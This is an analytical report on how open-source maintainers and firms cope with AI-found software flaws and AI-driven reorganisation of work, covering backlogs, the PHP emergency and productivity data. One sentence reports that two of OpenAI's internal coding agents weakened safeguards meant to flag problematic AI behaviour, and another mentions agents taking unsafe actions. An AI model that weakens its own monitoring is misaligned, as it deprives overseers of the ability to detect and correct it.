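Since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, outsiders have been able to track software security's adaptation almost month by month. The model's general abilities were only a few months ahead of the earlier trend, but the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme, soon used it to find flaws much faster than anyone could fix them.

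By 22 May, according to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of "high" or "critical" severity. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. This was good evidence that Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack, but much weaker evidence that it could defeat a well-defended company, since even the newer Mythos 5 failed on the hardest of AISI's later, better-protected networks.

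### From a suspected flaw to an installed repair

Most of the public evidence concerns open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many of the maintainers who look after this software are volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet relies on.

Every flaw starts as a candidate, a possible problem flagged by the model. A security researcher tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and checks whether anyone has already fixed it. If it is real and new, the researcher reports it to the maintainers, who confirm the flaw, write a patch (a change to the code that removes it) and publish a new version. Users are no safer until they install that version. Finders normally keep a flaw secret for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever is sooner, to give users time to update.

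By 22 May, most of Anthropic's candidates had not got past the first step.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Assessed and real | 1,587 |
| Assessed, real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws with a patch | 75 |

If the other candidates rated as serious resemble the 1,752 that people assessed, Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. That supports Anthropic's claim in April that the model had found thousands. The 530 reported flaws include 175 that only the model had rated, so they are not a subset of the 1,094. Anthropic reported those 175 because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws had not yet been reported.

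Finding software flaws became cheap because models improved quickly and a company can run many copies of them at once. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

Checking a flaw still takes people who know the program and how others use it. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that curl's seven-person security team handled three or four reports a week. Assessing one could take from hours to several days and usually involved several people, though most reports turned out not to describe a security problem. Flaws may also need fixing in several versions of a program. In October 2026, Stenberg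 published a version of curl that fixed 24 flaws, then prepared 55 separate patches for people using three older versions.

Even announcing a flaw takes research. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, publishes advisories that tell users which versions of a program are affected. *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) explains that GitHub's staff can check a well-prepared advisory in a few minutes. Other advisories name a package that could be any of three unrelated ones, or leave out the affected versions, which someone then has to work out from years of code changes. GitHub now gives its staff AI tools for this research but leaves every decision to a person, because publishing unchecked advisories would cause many false alarms.

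### How a backlog grows

Private reports of flaws on GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. GitHub's staff published 1,560 checked advisories in May, more than five times the usual number, but still fell behind. New advisories had been taking about a week to appear, but a significant share began to take several weeks.

This surge began before Mythos Preview. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), reports across GitHub quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described projects that used to get two or three reports a week and were now getting hundreds at once. Anyone could set an autonomous agent to look for bugs and report the results, and many of the people doing so could not answer the maintainers' questions.

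The arithmetic of a backlog is simple:

new backlog = old backlog + arrivals − completed work

Suppose a team can handle 10 reports a week and 12 arrive. This small excess leaves 104 reports waiting after a year, and if the team takes them in order, a new one waits more than ten weeks. If arrivals then fall to 8 a week, clearing the backlog takes another year. The team could shorten the wait for dangerous flaws by taking the serious reports first, but it would have to read every report to know which were serious.

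Anthropic's own figures show the same pattern on a larger scale. The table compares its May counts for flaws of all severities with the latest counts on its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Of these, real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
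| Reports that maintainers answered | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The share of reports they answered fell from 91% to 71%.

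Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Such an average can't include flaws that are still unpatched, so it may understate how long repairs take.

### How many flaws maintainers have repaired

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs by 2 November, only 15 of them since early September. Its author, Patrick Garrity, calls this a "staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Cornelißen runs a rival AI scanner, and Anthropic also has an interest in the result, so it helps to look at how each number is produced.

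The dashboard's 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list in which each finding first appears as a hash, a string of characters that lets Anthropic later prove it knew about the flaw on a certain date without revealing the flaw early. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company names the project and the type of flaw only after the period of secrecy ends.

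The lower count therefore probably leaves out flaws that maintainers have patched but Anthropic is still keeping secret. The ledger's other totals support this. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 4,866 entries marked as reported. Adding the 217 gives 5,083, four short of the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports, so the entries marked as reported very likely include the missing 412 repairs. For the same reason, the 15 new entries since September are a poor measure of how fast maintainers work.

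The number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic uses the label for findings that match another of its own, so Garrity is also wrong to take them as evidence that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. The duplicates are still a problem, because Anthropic had already sent many of them to maintainers, who may have investigated the same bug twice. Garrity is right to doubt that the share of checked findings confirmed as real, 94.2%, is a good measure of the program's usefulness. Outside firms have checked only a sixth of all candidates, and the confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will never fix.

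The count of 629 repairs is uncertain. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to look for the patch itself. The total also excludes flaws that Glasswing partners fix in their own products. It may overstate how much safer users are, because some may not have installed the published patches. Dividing the repairs by all 37,966 candidates would not give a useful repair rate, since most candidates are still unconfirmed.

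### Companies, volunteers and banks

Companies that own their code have coped much better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. These results come from Anthropic's account, which does not give the number of bugs Cloudflare fixed.

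In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used a less capable public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The two sets of flaws are not comparable, but Anthropic's explanation for the difference is convincing. A company can tell its engineers to fix its own code, while an outsider who finds a flaw in open-source software has to persuade a volunteer to fix it.

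Volunteers also cannot hire more staff when the work increases. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, used to get about nine security messages a month and was getting roughly 70 by August. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, another encryption library, announced that they will stop work on it in April 2027, though possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. Stenberg doubts that a skilled new team will take over by then.

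Even banks, which have money and security staff, struggle to fix some flaws because much of the software they run belongs to other people. Quincy Castro, head of security at the software supplier Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix". His company sells help with this problem, so he has a reason to emphasise it, but the difficulty is real. A bank can find a flaw in an open-source library within hours, but may then have to wait for volunteers to patch it and for its suppliers to include the patch in their products.

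Until a flaw is patched, banks can reduce the harm it could do. Anthropic recommends long-established precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed records of network activity, because they do not depend on a particular patch arriving in time. Mythos Preview also helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

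### New rules for reporting flaws

In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because people were using AI to produce large numbers of worthless ones. During the spring, the problem became too many good reports. In one week in October, Stenberg received about ten reports a day, up from three or four a week a year earlier, and had thirteen confirmed flaws waiting for a fix.

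The curl team changed its rules within days. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help check them, and has kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws. He accepts the risk because over 90% of reports fall below high severity and his team was close to the limit of what it could manage. He considered ignoring the least serious flaws, but if curl refuses to register a real flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, someone else can appeal and register it anyway.

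Other changes at curl limit how much of the team's time each contributor can take. curl's policy tells people to explain a flaw briefly and in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated text. A contributor may have at most two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not AI helped write them. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) explains how outsiders can follow each public report and challenge the team's decision.

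The Linux kernel's maintainers now also handle AI-found bugs publicly. According to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, they reason that keeping such a bug secret achieves little because several people with similar tools will probably find it. They require reporters to include a tested way to reproduce the bug, so reporters do part of the checking.

Anthropic responded by letting some projects skip its queue. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which scans important open-source projects for free and sends the findings straight to maintainers, with no human review. Projects have to opt in. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the tool is meant for projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws, so it offers little to those under the most pressure.

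Early results from curl show that maintainers receive less reliable reports when nobody checks the findings first. Of 34 public reports from the scanner, Stenberg's team decided that 19 did not describe security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to judge nine. Only 24% of the judged reports were real flaws, compared with 94% of the findings that outside firms had reviewed. Part of the gap arises because the firms count a bug as real even if maintainers see no reason to fix it. The sample is also small and comes from one well-tested program.

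GitHub and Microsoft tried filtering findings before maintainers saw them. They used MDASH, a Microsoft system whose separate AI agents look for flaws, debate them, test whether they are real and remove duplicates (InfoQ, 2026). *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which the two companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. The average was about 16 per project, which a small team could reasonably get through. Filtering this strictly may discard some real flaws, but maintainers who receive thousands of findings will miss some too.

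Even when a bug report has been checked, maintainers still have to write the patch. The security firm Trail of Bits sends fixes with its findings. By August it had reported 2,036 possible bugs in 70 programs, and maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%. The corresponding share for Anthropic's reports in November was 12%. The comparison is rough because the two programmes cover different software and count differently, but it suggests that maintainers act sooner when a report includes a fix.

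In August, TNW (2026) reported that Anthropic had set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects and partly to automate the work. Credits for running AI models do little for a project that is short of experienced maintainers' time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, argued in ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* that grants alone would not solve the problem, and he wanted people to help maintainers sort through the reports.

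### The PHP emergency

How slowly people repair ordinary flaws is a poor guide to how fast they can act in an emergency. In October 2026, they had only days to protect PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites.

Researchers found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). In 2026, researchers at the firm Calif used AI to show that an attacker could exploit them. They reported the problem privately, and the PHP project prepared patches for release on 21 October.

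*PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches appeared. Someone leaked the flaws on 20 October, the day before the planned release, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that widespread attempts began soon after the patches came out. Publishing a patch protects those who install it but also helps attackers locate the flaw, so anyone who updates slowly is in more danger than before.

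Some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, limited access to their websites until they were safe. Many other operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked. With an up-to-date list of their software, they could have answered the first question in minutes. The PHP project had released patches for only four recent versions, and many servers ran older ones. Their owners often had to do a larger upgrade first, under pressure and with a higher risk of breaking the site.

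Whittaker concludes that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but it had no reports of mass exploitation. Ferreira's (2026) headline in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* describes the attack as ravaging servers, which therefore looks exaggerated.

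Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security profession overreacted. A successful defence and a false alarm can look much the same afterwards, but the servers that went unpatched for weeks could help to tell them apart. If attackers broke into many of those but few patched ones, the rush to update was worth it. If they broke into few of either, the flaws may have been too difficult to exploit, and some of the emergency measures were probably unnecessary.

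The emergency also raises a difficulty for curl's approach. Stenberg complains that AI models report combinations of settings that nobody would use, and he wants to reject more of these reports, reasonably, since his team cannot fix everything. But PHP's maintainers made a similar judgement in 2024, which was probably sensible with the tools of the time, and better tools later proved it wrong. Maintainers may now have to re-examine old bugs each time models improve, and counts of new reports leave out that work.

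### The case that the danger was overstated

By 9 November, Garrity had found 442 entries in the CVE catalogue that credited Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published during the year. His strongest evidence is that attackers had used only two of the 442. This fits Nathan Lambert's observation that little visible harm followed when open-weight models reached a similar level of hacking skill in late August.

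The 0.5% is a poor measure of what AI has found, because it leaves out unpublished flaws, most of what the Glasswing partners fixed privately and everything that other people found with similar tools. The low number of attacks is harder to dismiss. It may be partly because maintainers usually learned of a flaw before attackers did and could publish the patch along with the catalogue entry. But most published flaws never lead to a known attack, whoever finds them. So we can't tell from two in 442 whether Mythos Preview's findings were unimportant or whether early warning kept people safe.

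Garrity's two main complaints are also in tension. If Anthropic's findings are mostly trivial, it matters little that maintainers have repaired so few, and the slow repairs are a serious failure only if many of the flaws are dangerous. The findings seem to be a mix of trivial and serious flaws. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude exaggerated, rating 91.5% of findings as serious, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3% of the flaws they assessed.

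Garrity himself had warned in June, also for VulnCheck, that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else, possibly an attacker, will discover the same flaw. By November, more than 4,000 reported flaws had no known patch, and criminals could download a model that was good at finding them. Attackers have had access to such a model for only about three months, too short a time to conclude that the unpatched flaws are harmless.

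The immediate wave of attacks feared early on has not happened. But as Anthropic also warned, people are finding flaws faster than they can fix them, and so far volunteer maintainers have borne much of the burden.

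## How firms reorganise work around stronger models

Open-source maintainers can now get long lists of possible flaws with little effort, but someone still has to check and repair each one. Firms have the same difficulty with other work. When a stronger model speeds up one step of a job, the firm gains little until it also changes the steps around it.

### Factory electrification and absorptive capacity

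In the late 1980s, computers were in wide use, but economists could not see their effect in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to supply half. Productivity growth in manufacturing picked up only in the 1920s.

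A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that owners had built their factories around that engine. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but left the work organised as before. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this often required a new factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that was still sound.

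An insurer that gives every claims clerk a chatbot but keeps the same process is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive belts. If five clerks each spend ten minutes on a claim, and the claim waits two days on each desk, halving the clerks' working time saves 25 minutes out of ten days. Customers will notice a difference only if fewer clerks handle each claim. That change should take less time than rebuilding a factory, though the insurer may first have to change contracts, computer permissions and rules about who can approve a payment.

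Firms also differ in how well they can use the same technology. In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this "absorptive capacity", which they defined as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. It depends largely on what the firm's staff already know, so a firm builds it partly by doing its own research. Two firms can therefore get very different results from the same model if only one has staff who can spot bad answers.

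### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation costs money before it brings any benefit, and the usual statistics measure that cost poorly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern a J-curve in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When employees redesign their work, they create something of lasting value. Statisticians count the labour but mostly do not count what it creates as output, so measured productivity falls at first. Later it rises too fast, because the firm benefits from an investment that the statistics left out.

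A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each produce £100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop their usual work to reorganise the firm around AI. Those ten then return to production, and each of the 100 employees produces 15% more than before.

| Year | Employees producing goods | Recorded output | Recorded output per employee | Output per employee, counting the reorganisation |
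|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | £10 million | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | £9 million | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | £9 million | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| 3 | 100 | £11.5 million | £115,000 | £115,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28% in one year, although the true gain over the starting level is 15%. The reorganisation costs £2 million in lost output and brings in £1.5 million a year, so it pays for itself after 16 months.

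The last column is based on the assumption that the reorganisation was worth what it cost. If it had failed, the recorded figures for the first two years would have been the same. A dip in productivity is therefore no evidence that a boom is coming, and people can easily use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result.

### One change to a program, before and after

Software firms had to reorganise early because models are especially good at writing code. Before coding agents, if an online shop wanted to change its refund rules, a team leader would assign the change to a programmer, who might spend 16 hours writing the code. A colleague would then spend two hours checking it before release.

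With an agent, the programmer spends an hour describing the change, and the agent writes and tests the code. She can have several agents working at once, so she now assigns work as her team leader used to. Her colleague checks code that no person wrote. If checking still takes two hours, the change needs three hours of human work instead of 18, a sixfold reduction. An agent that needed no instructions would raise this only to ninefold, because checking has become the bottleneck. If checking takes four hours because nobody can explain the code, the reduction falls to 3.6-fold.

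Agents' code can also pass its tests and still need work. METR (2025) gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked, but maintainers could not have used it as it stood because of poor quality, formatting or test coverage. Models have improved a great deal since then, but people still have to check their work. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases in which scientists used agents to update old research programs, and much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results.

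OpenAI has gone further than most firms. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Brian Yang, whose team built ChatGPT's advertising product without any human-written code. The team used several layers of tests, ran agents in isolated environments and reviewed proposed changes in batches. Yang described engineers as managers of agents. He had seen agents write sloppy code and take unsafe actions, and he advised other firms to adopt agents gradually.

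A firm can relieve the bottleneck by automating some checks, as long as agents cannot alter them. OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

If the shop's new code wrongly refuses refunds, the shop will normally still owe its customers the money, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Responsibility inside the firm is harder to settle. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use. A person still makes the decision, but an engineer who gets 40 such requests in an afternoon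 can't examine them all. She might be blamed for a bad repair she had no real chance to prevent.

### How far the AI laboratories have gone

AI laboratories adopt new models fastest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's November estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
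|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These estimates come from everyday work, not a controlled test. The September edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the basic approach. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether researchers' requests had succeeded, and grouped the requests by the estimated time a person would need. It left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which may have differed from the rest. The company updated its method for the November comparison.

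Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. If they gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and model-serving tasks, the two success rates above would average 52%. If four-fifths of the tasks were monitoring, the average would be 68%, even though the agents had not improved. OpenAI warns that such changes could explain part of the rise. The figures cover only tasks researchers chose to delegate, so they do not mean that AI does 46% of the company's research.

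In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities.

The way people work at OpenAI has changed. Attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. By October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. These figures show heavy use but don't measure the quality of the research, and staff OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop".

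OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40%. If output depended only on labour, this would imply that each remaining person did at least two-thirds more work with agents than without them. The question was hypothetical, however.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad request, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The two companies measure different things, so we cannot tell from their percentages which is further ahead.

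Few firms are as well placed to adopt AI as the AI laboratories, whose own staff build the models. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the laboratories have about as much absorptive capacity for AI as any organisation could.

### Ordinary firms

Most firms are at a much earlier stage. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a representative US survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%, because large firms use AI more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 17% to 20% between December and early May. By August, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, the share ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest.

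Workers report more use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some may use it without their employer's knowledge. A survey of firms also counts each large firm only once, however many people it employs.

Comparisons with earlier years need care because the Census Bureau has broadened its question about AI. Until November 2025 it asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about use in any business function, so more firms answer yes (Federal Reserve, 2026). The answers also don't show how much a firm uses AI. A firm where one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot gives the same answer as one that has rebuilt its whole customer service around agents. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and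 colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper written mostly in June, concludes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

### What the productivity figures show

US productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's increase of about 1.2% continued for a year. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Output rose while hours worked stayed the same, which looks like what AI's supporters predicted, but quarterly figures are volatile, as Mutikani (2026) points out in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. The estimate for this quarter was 3.6% before the revision.

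Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT was released. Carollo and colleagues think the improvement mostly reflects causes older than generative AI, and that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity so far.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026), who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, separates the spending on AI from the benefits of using it. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large boom because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the total is about 0.6%. All of this comes from extra demand and would appear even if no firm had learned to work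 better with AI. Furman does see signs of higher productivity from using AI, but calls them "debatable and not large".

*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports more detailed remarks that Furman had made in July. He said that some firms had become less productive because they had hired people to work out how to use AI, as the J-curve predicts. Most had not seriously begun, while perhaps 10% had found out how to use it and were gaining a lot. Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. If the successful firms produce a tenth of the country's output, their average gain would have to be about 5%, or more if losses at other firms offset part of it. He expected productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year, well below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

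Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, disagreed. He calculated that productivity had fallen in 2026 once he allowed for the amount of equipment workers had, but he spoke before the strong third quarter. The economist Alex Imas wrote in the first version of *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's benefits were not yet visible in national statistics, but after a large upward revision in March he thought they were starting to appear.

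Studies of particular tasks find much larger effects. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but gains of about 30% in two uses. These results are compatible. If a task takes up 10% of a firm's working time and AI makes people 30% more productive at it, the firm saves only 2.3% of its total hours. It then has to find useful work to fill that time.

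### Two readings of capability overhang

Existing models can apparently do far more than most firms use them for. This capability overhang may mean that firms could still gain a lot from the models they already have. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argued that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, while existing systems could do much more. Furman is optimistic for the same reason, and expects further gains even if models never improve again.

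The other explanation is that models are less useful than their test scores suggest, so firms are right to be cautious. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, identifies agents' poor performance on open-ended research as an unsolved problem. Naam's comparison of time horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google also suggests that tests exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work.

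There is evidence for both explanations. OpenAI's researchers have excellent models and know how to use them, yet in October agents still failed to finish 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Inexperience is unlikely to explain most of those failures, so some of the overhang must come from unreliable models. But firms can all buy much the same models, so unreliability does not explain why a tenth of them gain a lot from AI while most have hardly begun. Some of that difference comes from the kind of work they do, and the rest is gains that the slower firms could still make.

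How useful an unreliable model is depends heavily on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent gets it right with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the person has to redo every failed task from scratch, delegating takes c + (1 − p)T hours on average, so it saves time only if c is less than pT. For a three-hour task and a 46% success rate, checking must take less than about 83 minutes. With half an hour of checking, the average falls from three hours to 2.1, but with two hours of checking it rises to 3.6. A firm that finds quicker ways to check work can therefore use up part of the overhang without a better model. The formula leaves out the harm from mistakes that the checker misses, which in a hospital could matter more than the time saved.

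### Whether to wait for the next model

Better models now arrive every few months, which gives firms a reason to delay expensive changes. Suppose the firm in the J-curve example knows that a new model will double the yearly gain from reorganising, from £1.5 million to £3 million. If it starts now, it finishes a year earlier than if it waits and earns £1.5 million in that year, but it then has to redo some of the work to suit the new model. Starting now is worthwhile if the rework costs less than £1.5 million, or three-quarters of the original £2 million.

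Whether a firm should reorganise now or wait depends on how much of the reorganisation will still be useful with the next model. Instructions written to get round one model's weaknesses may soon be useless, but good tests, clear records and rules about who approves what should last much longer. Firms that start with these have less to redo. Unlike firms that wait, they also build absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise and use new knowledge from outside. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm that fails to invest early in a fast-moving field may later be unable to recognise the opportunities in it.

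US firms do not seem to be delaying their plans to use AI much. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, described by TechInformed, compared the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that did six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. If many firms had held back for a better model, the second figure should have been lower. The comparison does not show whether firms that already use AI are delaying deeper changes, or how often they have to redo them.

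Early adopters' stated reasons for using AI did not reliably match the later results in their industries. A firm may therefore have to try AI to find out where it helps, and a detailed plan could be out of date before anyone carries it out. Small trials are easier to repeat when the next model arrives. If a trial fails, a firm that has kept the test tasks can rerun them on the new model in an afternoon.

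## How individuals adjust

Most individuals have to learn what a new model does well from daily use, since they lack the set of test tasks that a firm may have. This learning can take weeks. They may also have to change which tasks they do, which can take months. Some will need a new job, and people who lose their jobs sometimes earn less for more than a decade.

### Learning what to trust a model with

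Even experts can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

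The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial's results no longer show how useful AI is. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It estimated that AI made the original group 18% faster and the newcomers 4% faster, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

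The programmers had some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a large saving. People can therefore choose sensible tasks to delegate and still overestimate how much time they save.

METR has since tried cheaper methods. It had an AI model review 5,305 records of its staff's work with a coding agent in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken without help. The seven staff members appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, but METR (2026) treats these figures as a rough upper limit. Some of the tasks were not worth doing without AI, and nobody spends the whole day on work that an agent can speed up. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings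 gets 20 hours' work done in eight, which is 2.5 times as fast overall.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but thought the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both findings could be true, since the people and the questions differed, but the trial is a good reason to doubt such memories. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the trial had been.

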